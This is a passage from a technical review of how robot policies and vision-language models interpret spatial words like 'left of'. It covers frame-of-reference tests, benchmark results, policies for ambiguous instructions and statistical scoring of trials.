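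| Policy | Questions answered by its vision-language model | L0 | L1 | L2 | L3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| π0.5 | 3 of 20 | 93.6% | 75.7% | 37.8% | 45.8% |
| Qwen3-VL-4B with action network | 19 of 20 | 67.9% | 6.3% | 31.1% | 14.8% |

A model's ability to say what is behind the blue cube isn't enough to make a robot reach for it. The comparison doesn't rule out a benefit from a better backbone, because π0.5 also had extensive earlier robot training. Qwen3-VL-4B also gave its 19 correct answers before it was trained to control a robot, and such training can erase a model's earlier abilities.

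To prevent that, Guo and colleagues mixed questions and answers about pictures into the robot training, using general photographs, pictures of the scene itself, or both. None of the three mixtures raised the L1 score above 3.5%. LangForce, a method that strengthens the statistical link between instruction and movement, left L1 at 6.3% and lowered L3 to zero. For π0.5, they also tried classifier-free guidance, which exaggerates the difference between what a policy does with and without the instruction. This lowered even the L0 score, from 93.6% to 55.9% at the milder setting and 43.6% at the stronger one. In a scene with 16 possible tasks, a policy without an instruction can only guess, so the difference that guidance amplifies is mostly noise.

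### Training changes that helped

Changing the order in which a policy learns has been more successful. Many vision-language-action models join a trained vision-language model to an action expert, a smaller, initially untrained network that produces the movements. A demonstration contains many camera images but only one sentence of instruction, so the action expert can lower its errors quickly by relying on the images and ignoring the instruction.

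Xu, Zhu and colleagues (2026), in *APT*, train the action expert without any sentences first. It learns which movements make sense in a scene, and only then does training add the instructions that select among them. They tested the method on a version of LIBERO that either swaps objects under the same command or asks for a different object in the same scene. These are the success rates on its Spatial suite:

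| Policy | Objects swapped | Different object requested |
|---|---|---|
| π0 | 0% | 0% |
| π0.5 | 20% | 1% |
| LangForce | 11% | 48% |
| APT | 62% | 62% |

LangForce followed new requests far better than π0.5 but did worse when objects were moved. Xu and colleagues suggest that it relies so heavily on the instruction that it makes too little use of the image. APT improved on both, although its average over all four suites was only 27%, compared with 11% for π0.5.

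An experiment with pick-and-place commands isolates the cause better because it changed only the training order. The success rate on unseen objects was 56% without the first stage and 84% with it. A common alternative, protecting the vision-language model from the action expert's early errors, gave 58% by itself. These tests vary the object and the container, so any benefit for direction words is still a guess.

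Freezing the language model may help too. In Spa-Bench, GR00T N1.7 succeeded in 81 of 120 familiar trials when training left its language model unchanged, and in 25 of 120 when training updated the whole model. The two versions also differed in learning rate and in how Tien-Smith and colleagues trimmed the recordings, so freezing may not explain the whole gap.

The most direct way to keep models from relying on memorized object positions is to train them on more varied scenes. Chen, Hou and colleagues added mirrored and shifted scenes to LIBERO, which made π0.5 more successful after objects were swapped. This is the closest result to the layout experiment that RoboFollow lacks.

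*Correcting WHERE, Preserving HOW* (2026) leaves the policy unchanged. A separate module locates the object that the command refers to, the system guides the gripper to a nearby position that resembles those in the demonstrations, and the policy then takes over. Success rates under new combinations rose by up to 56.8 percentage points in simulation and 75.0 on a real robot. Gains of that size suggest that the policies could still grasp and had mainly been going to the wrong place. If the command contains "left of", however, the module has to interpret it, so testing spatial relations on the whole system mostly measures the module.

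The company Physical Intelligence, which also developed π0 and π0.5, makes the broadest claims of progress. *π0.7* (Ai, Amin and colleagues, 2026) describes a policy that learned from many kinds of robots, videos of people and failed attempts, with each attempt labeled for speed and quality. Its instructions can include a subgoal image, a generated picture of how the scene should look a few seconds later. In six kitchens and bedrooms that were new to it, π0.7 followed sequences of three to six instructions significantly better than π0.5 and π0.6.

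It also did better on tasks that reversed patterns in its training data. The training demonstrations put dishes in one bin and rubbish in another, and the test asked for the reverse. On a second reversed task, moving food from the microwave to the fridge, the subgoal images were critical to success. The image generator may likewise determine where "left of the fork" is before the policy moves, so a tester should run relation commands with and without the images.

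The evidence on direction words is limited. Ai and colleagues included "put the spoon to the left of the fork" and the same command with "right" among their standard instructions, and the older models also succeeded on these. The gains appeared on less usual requests, such as picking up the fruit on the largest plate. π0.5 thus handled left and right in this test without extra training for the task, but its RoboFollow score fell by half after it was trained on a single layout. Narrow training may have weakened an ability it already had, but the two tests differ too much to establish this.

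Variety in the training data seems to have contributed to π0.7's results. Removing the most varied fifth of the robot data clearly hurt its performance on short new tasks, much more than removing a random fifth did. Ai and colleagues caution that with so much data they often can't tell whether a task is new to the model. The spoon commands are worded much like ones in the training data, so they don't test a held-out combination, meaning a relation and an object that the robot data never pair. Nobody has published such a test for π0.7.

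## Finding out which frame of reference an agent uses

Scores in these robot tests depend on which frame of reference the labels use. In Spa-Bench, a policy that interpreted "left" from the picture instead of from the robot's perspective would fail every left-right trial, with new and familiar object pairs alike, however well it generalized. To distinguish this policy from one that hasn't learned the relation, the tester has to find out which frame it uses.

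### Turning one thing at a time

In the chair scene from the section on frames, each reading of the command "bring me the ball left of the chair" picks out a different ball. The agent stands south of the chair and faces north, the chair faces west, and the speaker stands north of the chair and faces south. This test adds a fourth ball to the north, which no reading selects, so that one ball lies a metre from the chair in each compass direction.

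The tester then makes three changes, restoring the original scene after each. First, the agent walks round to the west side of the chair and faces east, toward it. Second, the chair turns to face east. Third, the speaker walks round to the west side and faces east. These are the predicted choices:

| Directions taken from | Original scene | Agent moves | Chair turns | Speaker moves |
|---|---|---|---|---|
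| Agent's view | west | **north** | west | west |
| Chair's own axes | south | south | **north** | south |
| Speaker's view | east | east | east | **north** |
| The room ("left" always means west) | west | west | west | west |

With each change, exactly one interpretation switches to the north ball, and the others still refer to the same balls as before. The last row shows the fixed-direction rule, which gives the same answer as the agent's own viewpoint until the agent moves.

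The tester could misjudge the agent's frame of reference from the original scene alone. An agent that takes the nearest ball picks the south one, as it would if it used the chair's axes, but it still picks the south ball after the chair turns. An agent that confuses left with right in its own view picks the east ball, as if it had used the speaker's point of view. That agent's choice stays the same when the speaker moves, but changes to the south ball when the agent moves.

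An agent choosing at random would match a given row in all four scenes about once in 256 attempts, so a few trials are enough to identify the frame of a consistent agent. An agent that mixes frames needs more trials, and the result is the percentage of its choices that match each reading.

The agent should walk round the chair instead of turning on the spot, because turning would take the chair out of view. If the agent is an arm bolted to a table, the tester can turn the chair, the balls and the speaker together in the opposite direction.

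"Behind" needs its own trials. If the chair faces the agent, the chair's back is on the far side, so "behind the chair" refers to the same ball whether the agent uses its own view (under the usual English convention) or the chair's axes, but "left of the chair" refers to opposite balls. If the chair faces away, the two frames give the same ball for "left" but different balls for "behind". If the chair stands sideways to the agent, as in the original scene, they give different balls for both words.

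The tester should also repeat the trials with commands that name the frame, such as "the ball on the chair's own left" or "left of the chair from where I'm standing". The first trials identify the agent's default frame, and the repeated trials test whether it can use a different one.

### What a camera behind the robot hides

Many robot set-ups place the camera behind or above the robot, pointing the way the robot faces. Suppose the speaker stands beside the robot, facing the same way, and the chair faces away from both. The left of the picture, the robot's left, the speaker's left and the chair's left are then all on the same side. All four readings select the same ball, so even a score of 100% doesn't show which reading the agent used. If the training scenes are arranged this way too, the demonstrations fit all four readings equally well. The agent's default then depends on its earlier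 training or on chance, and shows only when someone turns the chair.

When a camera faces the robot, directions in the image differ from directions relative to the robot's body. The prompt in *VoLo* (2026), a system for long manipulation tasks, includes a warning that such a camera reverses both left-right and front-behind. A robot with several cameras also has several views of its own. *Seeing Across Views* (2025) describes a question about a robot's left gripper in which GPT-5 chose "forward" based on the head camera's view, but the correct movement in the gripper's own coordinates was backward.

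Moving the camera can also make the policy fail for reasons unrelated to language. As *From Fixed to Free Cameras* (2026) explains, a standard vision-language-action model receives a camera image but gives its movements in coordinates based on the robot. *WARP-VLA* (2026) notes that a new viewpoint changes both how the scene looks and how the image corresponds to those coordinates. The arm may then miss everything it reaches for. A command without a relation, such as "pick up the red ball", is a good control from each camera position. If it fails too, the relation trials from that position can't be interpreted. Turning the chair or moving the speaker doesn't move the camera or robot, so those changes should come first.

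### Default frames in vision-language models

Most evidence about default frames comes from models that answer questions about pictures. In 2024, Lee and colleagues built COMFORT to study these frames and tested nine vision-language models with it. In one part, a basketball moves around an object with a clear front, such as a car or a sofa, in steps of 10°, while a person in the picture serves as the addressee. The model answers yes or no to questions like "Is the basketball to the left of the car?" The question specifies the camera's viewpoint, the person's, the car's or none.

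For each frame, the researchers compared the model's answers with an ideal curve:

ε = √[ (1/*n*) Σᵢ (*p*ᵢ − λ(θᵢ))² ], where λ(θ) = (1 + cos θ)/2.

Here θ is the angle between the ball's position and the ideal direction in that frame. The curve λ falls from 1 in the ideal direction to ½ at a right angle and 0 on the opposite side. The model's probability of answering "yes" is *p*, rescaled to run from 0 to 1 because these models say "yes" too readily. The frame with the smallest error ε is the model's default, and random answers give an error of about 0.46. These are the errors for four of the models when the question named no viewpoint:

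| Model | Camera's view | Object's own axes | Addressee's view |
|---|---|---|---|
| InternLM-XComposer2 | 0.16 | 0.54 | 0.51 |
| LLaVA-1.5-7B | 0.21 | 0.46 | 0.43 |
| GPT-4o | 0.35 | 0.51 | 0.51 |
| InstructBLIP-7B | 0.42 | 0.42 | 0.42 |

Six of the nine models preferred the camera's view and followed the English convention of reflection for objects without a front. The other three, all from the BLIP family, showed no clear preference and often made mistakes about which objects were in the picture.

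The averages don't show how results differed between words. For "left", GPT-4o's error was 0.35 from the camera's view and 0.59 by the object's own axes. For "behind", the errors were 0.38 and 0.37, so it had no clear default. COMFORT also can't separate every pair of frames. For "in front of" and "behind", the errors for the object's axes and the addressee's view are identical in all nine models. We would expect this if the scored objects faced the addressee, because those two readings always agree in that arrangement.

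Naming a frame of reference in the question hardly helped. GPT-4o was right 78.3% of the time when the question named the camera's viewpoint, but its average over all three named frames was 60.3%. It must therefore have averaged about 51% on the other two, where guessing gives 50%. XComposer2's accuracy fell from 92.6% to 85.6% when the question named the viewpoint it was already using.

Lee and colleagues also checked whether a model's answers for opposite words are consistent. A model that gives a probability of 0.9 that the ball is on the left should give 0.1 that it is on the right. They write that GPT-4o did not do significantly better than random answers on this check, but the errors they report are 0.14 to 0.17 for GPT-4o and 0.44 for random answers. There is better evidence that GPT-4o's answers are unsteady, because its probabilities fluctuated more than random ones did as the ball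 moved round the object.

Finally, they asked GPT-4o the questions in 109 languages. In nearly all of them, its answers best fit a viewer-based frame, and they followed the English convention even where speakers prefer another. In Hausa, for example, the error was 0.41 under the English convention and 0.53 under the one that Hausa speakers favour. Google's software translated the questions, which may have contributed to this result, but a robot that followed the English convention would go to the wrong side of a tree when many Hausa speakers gave it instructions.

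### Answering from a named viewpoint

COMFORT's pictures are artificial. *ViewSpatial-Bench* (Li, Li and colleagues, 2025) uses photographs and scans of real rooms for its 5,700 multiple-choice questions. Every question fixes the viewpoint, so the benchmark measures whether a model can use a given frame, not which frame it uses by default. In one question, the model must say where the sofa is if you stand at the bookshelf and face the window. On the floor plan, the sofa is 1 metre ahead of you and 2 metres to the right, so it is 63° to the right of straight ahead, which counts as "front-right".

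GPT-4o got 35.0% right overall and Gemini 2.0 Flash 32.6%, while random guessing gives 26.3%. The paper's averages are higher for questions from a person's viewpoint (35.7%) than for questions from the camera's (33.2%), although its abstract concludes that models do better from the camera's perspective.

Separating the two types of question mostly resolves the contradiction. One type asks which way somebody is looking. The ten untrained models in the main comparison averaged about 25% on it from the camera's viewpoint and 43% from the person's own. People usually look straight ahead, so "front" may often be the correct answer from their own viewpoint. The other type, which is closer to our subject, asks where one thing is relative to another. There the models averaged about 38% from the camera's viewpoint and 37% from that of a person in the picture. Guessing would score 25% and 31% respectively,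 so the models beat chance by about 13 points from the camera's viewpoint but only 6 from the person's. This supports the abstract's conclusion, though less strongly than its wording suggests.

Li and colleagues then trained a small model on 43,000 similar questions, and its score on the benchmark rose from 35.9% to 82.1%. Its score on a separate benchmark's questions about relative direction rose only from 46.0% to 46.9%. The model had improved much more at answering the first benchmark's kind of question than at changing viewpoint.

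Wang, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Allocentric Perceiver*, gave models the questions from ViewSpatial-Bench without the pictures. Qwen2.5-VL-7B's accuracy fell by 14.80 percentage points on camera-based questions but rose by 1.12 points on questions from another viewpoint, which require a change of frame.

Wang and colleagues argue that the picture interferes with answering such questions. Internet captions use "left of the man" for both the man's left and the left of the picture, so a model learns conflicting meanings, and seeing the picture biases it toward the second. A simpler explanation is that the model was so close to guessing on these questions that its accuracy could not fall much. A gain of 1.12 points is too small to show which explanation is right.

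Another of their results is stronger evidence that models stick to the camera's frame. On a two-way question about whether something is to an object's left or right, guessing gives 50%. All 12 models they tested without their own method scored between 34% and 46%, including GPT-5-mini at 46.4% and Gemini 2.5 Pro at 38.1%. Scores well below 50% suggest a rule that regularly gives the opposite answer. On the matching question about front and behind, the same models scored 56% to 81%. A model that uses the camera's frame would produce this pattern if most of the objects face the camera, because the camera's frame and the object's then agree about "behind" but disagree about "left".

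One remedy is to have other programs change the frame of reference for the model. They estimate where the objects are in three dimensions and which way the reference object faces, then convert the positions to that object's axes and give the model the coordinates as text. This raised GPT-4o's average on questions from another viewpoint from 39.8% to 50.8%, where guessing would score 34.0%. As with the logic program that solved gSCAN, a good score then depends largely on rules that people supplied.

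### Tests that end in an action

A model can answer a question about "left" one way while a robot built on it acts another way, as the Qwen3-VL policy in the RoboFollow experiments showed. *InstructMove* (2026), a manipulation benchmark, criticises two well-known spatial question sets, EmbSpatial-Bench and RoboSpatial, on this point, since no robot behaviour in them depends on the spatial phrase.

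Two recent tests come closer by asking the model to point. Shirasaka, Zhang and Bisk (2026), in *Contextual Observer Grounding*, gave models up to 30 pictures of a simulated house and a sentence in which, for example, a speaker recalls noticing a book to the left of the bed while changing the bulb in a floor lamp. The book is usually absent from the pictures. The model has to work out where the speaker was and mark where the book should be. GPT-5.4 missed by 0.315 of the picture's width on average when the sentence only hinted at the speaker's position, and by 0.311 when it named the lamp. The error fell to 0.189 when the model instead received a picture from the speaker's position. Knowing where the speaker stood therefore helped the model little unless it was shown the view from there. These errors are distances, so they don't show how often a model chose the wrong side of the bed rather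 than pointing imprecisely to the correct side.

*Technical Report of RoboSpatial Challenge at CVPR 2026* (Xie, Lv and colleagues, 2026) describes the winning entry in a contest that included marking free space beside an object. The team's model, RoboBrain2.5, interpreted "right of the chair" from the camera's viewpoint by default. The team explained to it how the chair's directions map onto the camera's, but it didn't reliably follow the explanation. So they had it judge which way the chair faced, rewrote the question in camera terms, and merged the answers to the original and rewritten questions. This added 1.7 to 3.3 points. Since the merged answer covers both readings, the gain doesn't show that the system identified the intended one.

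The clearest test with a moving robot comes from Chen and colleagues, who trained AlloEgo-VLM to describe each scene in both frames. A simulated robot received commands such as "find the plant right of the sofa" in rooms with several similar objects. It succeeded if it chose the right one and stopped within 1.5 metres of it. For commands that named no frame, the researchers counted the reference object's own axes as correct. The table compares the tuned model with its untuned base, Qwen2.5-VL, by successes in ten trials:

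| Reference object | No frame named, base | No frame named, tuned | "From your perspective", base | "From your perspective", tuned |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Table | 10 | 10 | 10 | 10 |
| Sofa facing the robot | 0 | 10 | 9 | 10 |
| Chair facing the robot | 2 | 10 | 8 | 9 |
| Chair facing left | 10 | 8 | 4 | 8 |
| Person facing the robot | 2 | 4 | 3 | 5 |
| Wheelchair facing away | 10 | 5 | 8 | 7 |

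The base model scored zero with the sofa, most likely because it went every time to the plant that was correct from its own view. Its nine successes "from your perspective" show that it could navigate and tell left from right. With the wheelchair, both frames select the same object, and the base model scored ten without changing its frame. The tuned model scored only five. Its choice of frame can't explain the lower score, and Chen and colleagues suggest that the wheelchair's direction was hard to see from some positions.

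The tuned model scored perfectly with the sofa under both wordings, which is good evidence that it can switch frames when the command requires it. The results with the sideways chair fit this conclusion less well, because the base model did worse when the command named its own perspective. The scenes also differ in more than the direction the reference object faces, so turning the same sofa through 180° would have been a better test.

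In this system, a language model plans the route, and the vision-language model describes each candidate plant to identify the one the command refers to. None of these studies turned the chair, the speaker and the robot separately when testing a vision-language-action model such as π0.5. The newest general-purpose model in the studies is GPT-5.4, so they give little guidance on the strongest models of late 2026. Anyone who needs to know a current agent's frame of reference will therefore have to measure it.

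### Three policies for ambiguous instructions

Once the tester knows which frame an agent uses, someone has to decide which frame it should use. The simplest policy is to fix one convention, such as the robot's own left and right. A fixed convention is easy to test and explain to users, and it makes the cause of a mistake obvious. Some evidence also suggests that people adapt to it. Lee and colleagues cite a 2006 study by Moratz and Tenbrink in which people instructing a robot preferred to describe things from the robot's perspective to help it understand.

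A fixed convention may need to define "left" separately for the instruction and for the model's output. The prompt for *MotorMind* (2026), which controls a robot through a general vision-language model, states that "left" in an instruction means the left of the external camera's picture and that "left" in the model's output means the robot's left. *VoLo* converts the user's direction once, then refers to the object by a visual description, such as "the grey container next to the red block", so that no later step can misinterpret the direction. With any convention, a visitor won't know which meaning the robot uses, and the robot may fetch the wrong cup without warning.

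A second policy is to infer the frame from the wording and the scene. The wording alone is enough for a phrase like "on my left". *Spatial Language Understanding for Object Search in Partially Observed City-scale Environments* (Zheng, Bayazit and colleagues, 2020) presents SLOOP, a system that handles less explicit phrases. A simulated drone searches a city map for an object after reading a description such as "the red Honda is behind Belmont". The writer of the description saw only a map, so the system has to guess which side of the building the writer treated as the front. A small neural network makes this guess from a picture of the surrounding streets and buildings. It was trained on four cities and tested on a fifth, and its errors for "front" were close to the disagreement between human annotators. "Left" and "right" were harder, because some writers meant the left of the map and others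 the left of a street.

The drone turns the description into a map of probabilities and plans its search accordingly. It earns 1,000 points for finding the object, loses 1,000 for a false report and pays 10 for each move, with later points counting for less. For descriptions with "front", the average results were:

| Method | Frame guessed well (15 trials) | Frame guessed badly (10 trials) | All 25 trials |
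|---|---|---|---|
| One inferred frame | 422 | −209 | 169 |
| Mixture of several readings | 223 | 94 | 161 |
| Landmark only, relation ignored | 256 | 281 | 247 |

A good guess about the frame of reference helped a great deal, but a bad one was worse than ignoring the spatial relation. At these rewards, inferring the frame would have to be right about 72% of the time to match the method that ignored the relation, but only 60% of the guesses were good. The mixture, which also allowed for readings such as "near the building", reduced both the harm from bad guesses and the benefit from good ones. With so few trials, the averages are very uncertain. Across all kinds of description, SLOOP found objects faster than the landmark method.

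*Perspective-corrected Spatial Referring Expression Generation for Human-Robot Interaction* (2021) suggests a less rigid way to make such guesses. Its robot keeps an estimated preference for each frame when it describes objects to people, because they may be using any of them. A robot that receives commands could do the same and update the estimates as it learns how a particular user speaks.

The third policy is to ask the user, which *PARAssist* (2026) identifies as the main way service robots have dealt with ambiguous requests. A question can prevent an error the robot could not otherwise notice. But questions take time, and the robot might need to ask them constantly. *A Model-Agnostic Approach for Semantically Driven Disambiguation in Human-Robot Interaction* (2024) reports that in 64% of instructions to fetch something, users left out the location or gave one that was wrong or ambiguous.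 Terashima, Yano and Tamukoh (2026), in *Adaptive Question Generation for Ambiguous Robot Instructions*, add that questions that are hard to answer lead to wrong or uncertain replies, and so to more questions.

Asking a question about position can also make the frame of reference ambiguous again. In *Interactive Visual Grounding of Referring Expressions for Human-Robot Interaction* (2018), a robot asked "do you mean this red cup?" and users could reply with a correction such as "no, the red cup on the right". The robot then has to work out whose right the user means. Some users said they had used phrases like "top left" only because the robot did. A robot that is unsure about the frame should therefore point, or ask about colour.

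The robot also has to detect that a command is ambiguous before it can ask for clarification. *3D Instruction Ambiguity Detection* (2026) includes the ambiguous command "move the chair near the table" in a room where several chairs are near the table, so the command fits several objects within a single frame. With "the ball left of the chair", each frame selects exactly one ball, but different frames select different balls. A robot that checks only its own frame will find one match and treat the command as clear. To detect the ambiguity, it has to find the target under every plausible frame and compare the results.

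This comparison also offers a way to combine the policies. Suppose that *p* is the probability of the likeliest target, *W* the cost of fetching the wrong object and *Q* the cost of a question that settles the matter. Asking is better when

(1 − *p*) *W* > *Q*.

If a wrong fetch is as bad as four questions, the robot should ask whenever *p* is below 75%. Suppose it gives its own view a probability of 50%, the speaker's 30% and the chair's 20%. In the chair scene, each frame picks out a different ball, so *p* is 50% and the robot should ask. If the speaker moves beside the robot, both of their views pick out the same ball, so *p* rises to 80% and the robot can act, even though its probabilities for the three frames haven't changed.

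A benchmark should score an agent against the policy it is supposed to follow. Under a fixed convention, only one ball is correct. If the agent is allowed to ask, asking is a good response in the chair scene but unnecessary when all the frames give the same answer.

### Frames and held-out pairs

An agent with an unexpected frame fails familiar commands as well as held-out ones. Imagine 100 held-out trials in the original chair scene, with labels taken from the agent's own view. Two invented agents make these choices:

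| | West ball (agent's view) | South ball (chair's axes) | East ball (speaker's view) | North ball |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First agent | 3 | 94 | 2 | 1 |
| Second agent | 26 | 25 | 23 | 26 |

The first agent scores 3%, although it applies "left of" to new pairs of objects almost without error. The second agent guesses and scores 26%. A tester who looks only at the scores will wrongly rank the second agent higher.

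The remedy is to identify the agent's frame by running the rotation trials on familiar pairs, and then score the held-out pairs by both the intended frame and the agent's own. Identifying the frame first matters because choosing whichever frame best fitted the held-out answers would give a guessing agent three chances to look consistent.

The problem is harder when the frame changes between training and test. Suppose the training commands use only balls and cylinders as reference objects, and the held-out commands use a chair. Balls and cylinders have no front, so the training data can't show whether the agent should use an object's own axes when it has them. At test, the agent may switch to the chair's axes, as some people do. It will then pass every familiar command and fail the new ones, just like an agent that never learned a general "left of". A fair split therefore includes objects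 with fronts in both training and test. Some training scenes show these objects turned sideways, so that the demonstrations make clear which frame the tester intends.

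## Scoring the test and locating the fault

Once the labels follow the intended frame, the tester has to decide what counts as a correct run and how many correct runs rule out luck. If the agent fails, the pattern of its wrong choices helps show which part of the agent is at fault.

### What counts as a correct run

For "walk to the blue square north of the red circle" on the first grid, where square A is correct and square B is the distractor, four possible answers score as follows:

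| Answer | Where the agent ends | Exact match | Correct final target | Intended square |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| walk, walk, turn right, walk, walk | on A | 1 | 1 | A |
| turn right, walk, walk, turn left, walk, walk | on A | 0 | 1 | A |
| walk, walk, turn right, walk | one cell short of A | 0 | 0 | A |
| walk, turn right, walk, walk, walk | on B | 0 | 0 | B |

Exact match marks the second answer wrong, although "north of" doesn't specify a route. Scoring the final target marks it correct but gives the last two answers the same zero. An intent score, like RoboFollow's, gives those two different scores. Before the runs start, the tester needs a rule for deciding which object the agent intended, such as the candidate nearest to the final cell or, for a robot, the first object the gripper touches.

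A robot's success rate is the share of runs in which it chooses correctly, multiplied by the share of those runs that it completes. Jiang, Cao and colleagues (2026), in *Encoded but Not in Control*, measured both after changing a familiar command to name a different object in the same scene. In simulation, π0.5 went for the newly named object in 13.0% of trials and the originally named one in 86.5%. It finished the new task in 11.5% of trials, so it completed nearly nine in ten of its attempts on the right object.

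### How many runs rule out chance

Suppose that an agent picks the right one of two squares in 58 of 100 held-out scenes. A common formula for the 95% interval, the range of true success rates that fit such a result reasonably well, is Wilson's:

[ *p* + *z*²/2*n* ± *z* √( *p*(1 − *p*)/*n* + *z*²/4*n*² ) ] / (1 + *z*²/*n*).

Here *p* is the observed rate, *n* is the number of scenes and *z* = 1.96. With *p* = 0.58 and *n* = 100, the interval is 0.577 ± 0.095, or about 48% to 67%. It includes 50%, so the agent may be guessing. With 580 correct out of 1,000, the interval would be 55% to 61%, which excludes 50%. If an agent's true rate is 58%, the tester needs about 300 scenes for an 80% chance of an interval that excludes 50%.

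The formula assumes that the runs are independent, but runs by the same trained network aren't independent when the question is how well a training method works. Suppose a tester trains five copies of a network from different training seeds, the random numbers that set the initial weights and the order of the data. On 100 scenes each, the copies score 99%, 98%, 52%, 51% and 50%. Treating these as 500 independent runs gives an average of 70% and an interval of 66% to 74%. Treating them as five results gives an interval from 38% to beyond 100%, a sign that the average describes none of the copies. Two copies learned the relation, and the other three are probably guessing. Bahdanau and colleagues' MAC networks showed a similar split on SQOOP, so the tester should list the score for every seed.

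An average over relations can mislead in the same way. Liao, Shen and colleagues (2026), in *Decodable Is Not Grounded*, tested Qwen2.5-VL-7B on directions seen from the camera. On two-way choices, it got 82% right for left and right, 59% for above and below, and 31% for front and back. The model was therefore good at the first pair, close to guessing on the second, and worse than chance on the third, but the average weighted by number of questions is about 66%, which suggests a modest ability with all three.

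Scoring each relation separately makes a false positive more likely. If an agent that is only guessing takes independent tests on eight relations, each with a 5% chance of a significant result by luck, the chance of at least one such result is about 34%. The tester should therefore set a stricter significance threshold for each relation or state in advance which relation matters.

### The same goal in different words

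*Same Goal, Different Words*, from October 2026, shows how much an average can hide. The three world-action models that Abbas and colleagues tested were Cosmos3 Nano, Cosmos3 Edge and FLUX 3 Action, and the 12 placement goals belonged to four simulated scenes. Each scene had eight starting arrangements, and each goal had three wordings:

- Direct: place the mustard bottle to the right of the raisin box.
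- Target-first: move the bottle so that the bottle is to the right of the box.
- Reference-first: move the bottle so that the box is to the left of the bottle.

That makes 3 × 12 × 8 × 3 = 864 runs. The researchers reset the scene to the same starting state before each wording, so they could compare the wordings run by run. A comparison scored +1 if only the target-first wording worked, −1 if only the other wording worked, and 0 if both worked or both failed. A placement counted as stable if the relation held for a full second while the object rested on its support, almost still and free of the gripper.

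The target-first wording led to a stable placement 12.2 percentage points more often than the reference-first wording, with a 95% interval of 8.6 to 15.4. To compute the interval, the researchers resampled the eight starts within each scene 10,000 times, keeping all runs from the same start together. The 864 runs therefore provide evidence from only 32 independent starts.

The gap varied greatly between scenes. Calculated from the published counts, it was 26.4 points for the mustard bottle, 16.7 for stacking bowls, 5.6 for a butter box and zero for a cube and a bowl. One goal, the mustard bottle to the right of the box, accounts for about half of the overall 12.2-point gap.

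The zero in the cube scene doesn't mean that wording made no difference there. These are the stable placements out of eight, with the target-first count before the reference-first one:

| Goal for the cube | Nano | Edge | FLUX | All three, out of 24 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Left of the bowl | 6 / 0 | 2 / 0 | 0 / 4 | 8 / 4 |
| Right of the bowl | 8 / 8 | 8 / 8 | 8 / 8 | 24 / 24 |
| In front of the bowl | 1 / 0 | 1 / 0 | 0 / 0 | 2 / 0 |
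| Behind the bowl | 0 / 7 | 0 / 0 | 1 / 0 | 1 / 7 |
| Total | 15 / 15 | 11 / 8 | 9 / 12 | 35 / 35 |

Nano's effects for different relations cancel out, and Edge's effects cancel FLUX's. One of Nano's seven successes with "behind" is the run in which the robot moved the bowl instead of the cube, and Abbas and colleagues don't report whether the same thing happened in any of the other six. If it happened in all six, the reference-first total would fall from 35 to 28 without those seven runs, and the target-first wording would lead in this scene too, by about seven points.

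The row for "right of the bowl" is perfect because the cube was already there at the start. The same was true of one butter goal and one mustard goal. These goals add nothing to the gap between wordings, but they raise the overall success rate, which was 43.2% for placements that were stable at any time in the run. Only 21.8% were stable in the final second. The study weights the four scenes equally, so a robot that never moved would have scored

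(¼ + ⅓ + ⅓ + 0) / 4 = 22.9%

on both measures. At the end of the run, the three models together did slightly worse than a robot that was switched off. In 119 of the 216 runs that began with the goal met, the final arrangement no longer passed. On the other nine goals, the raw rates were 25.8% at any time and 14.5% at the end.

Part of this loss comes from making the robots continue for the full 20 to 40 seconds, but the difference between the two measures isn't unique to these models. *Causal Analysis of Robot Foundation Models Enables Efficiency Gains* (2026) reports that MolmoBot, a vision-language-action model, put one object next to another at some point in 21.2% of runs, but the objects were next to each other at the end in 15.1%. A tester should publish both figures and separately score the goals that are already true at the start. Those goals test a different skill, which is whether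 a robot does nothing when it should. Tien-Smith and colleagues found that three policies correctly did nothing in 80–85% of trials when the number of objects already matched the request, and in none when the command referred to a nonexistent position in a row.

Abbas and colleagues tested one released version of each model, so their results give no information about differences between training seeds.

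### Testing the language component alone

Abbas and colleagues then questioned the language model inside each policy, without the robot. The model had to name the object to move, the reference object and the final relation, and all three had to be right. They used ten of the goals and left out those involving bowls, whose reference-first wording was ambiguous.

| Policy | Target-first, text only | Reference-first, text only | Reference-first, with images and camera descriptions |
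|---|---|---|---|
| Nano | 10 of 10 | 10 of 10 | 89.9% |
| Edge | 8 of 10 | 4 of 10 | 23.3% |
| FLUX | 10 of 10 | 4 of 10 | policy uses this model for text only |

All six of the FLUX encoder's errors reversed the relation. When the instruction was to move the bottle so that the box is to its left, the encoder's answer put the bottle on the left. This is consistent with the robot's results, where FLUX's stable placements for that goal fell from eight of eight to two of eight with the reference-first wording.

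Nano's fell from eight to zero on the same goal, but its language model had interpreted the command correctly, with and without images. Misreading the command is therefore a good explanation for FLUX but a poor one for Nano, whose fault probably arises later. The evidence is indirect in both cases, because a model's answer to a question may not match the goal the policy acts on.

A further control tests whether errors come from the reversed relation or from the order of the nouns. It uses eight pairs of commands, such as "Relative to the bowl, place the Rubik's cube to the left" and the same command with "relative to the bowl" at the end. Only the position of the reference object in the sentence changes. From text alone, Nano's model and the FLUX encoder got all 16 commands right. This suggests that the FLUX encoder has trouble converting "left" into "right", not with an early mention of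 the reference object. Edge's model got all eight right with the reference object last but only five with it first, so word order may matter for that model too.

The researchers also tried to test perception by asking the models whether a picture showed the requested relation. The models answered no to nearly every item. Their balanced accuracy, the average of their accuracy on true items and on false items, was between 48.5% and 50.1%. The same answers could have scored high on plain accuracy if most items had been false.

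A world-action model's predicted images can also help locate the fault. If they show the bottle going to the wrong side, the fault lies before the movement. Abbas and colleagues had two vision-language models label one predicted clip from each run, but the two models' labels for the final relation matched in only 20.1% of clips. The labels also didn't help predict errors. Human viewers might do better, though a clip of about two seconds often ends before the robot has put anything down.

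### Attention maps

Attention maps are the easiest way to look inside an agent, but they are the weakest evidence of what caused a fault. Sikarwar and colleagues' earlier analysis of gSCAN showed that attention can be on the correct cell in failed trials. In one example from Jiang and colleagues, changing "tomato sauce" to "BBQ sauce" in a command to π0.5 left attention from the words for the new object on the tomato sauce, which the robot then grasped. Here the map matches the behaviour, but it doesn't show that attention caused the mistake.

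The amount of attention the command receives is also a poor measure of its influence. In the same study, the command's words accounted for about 1.7% of the action network's attention to its inputs when π0.5 was tested in the simulator RoboTwin, yet replacing the command with a random sentence cut the success rate from 72.8% to 48.9%. In LIBERO, the share was between 25.6% and 27.9% in every suite, but a random sentence cut success to 66.4% on Spatial and to 11.7% on Goal.

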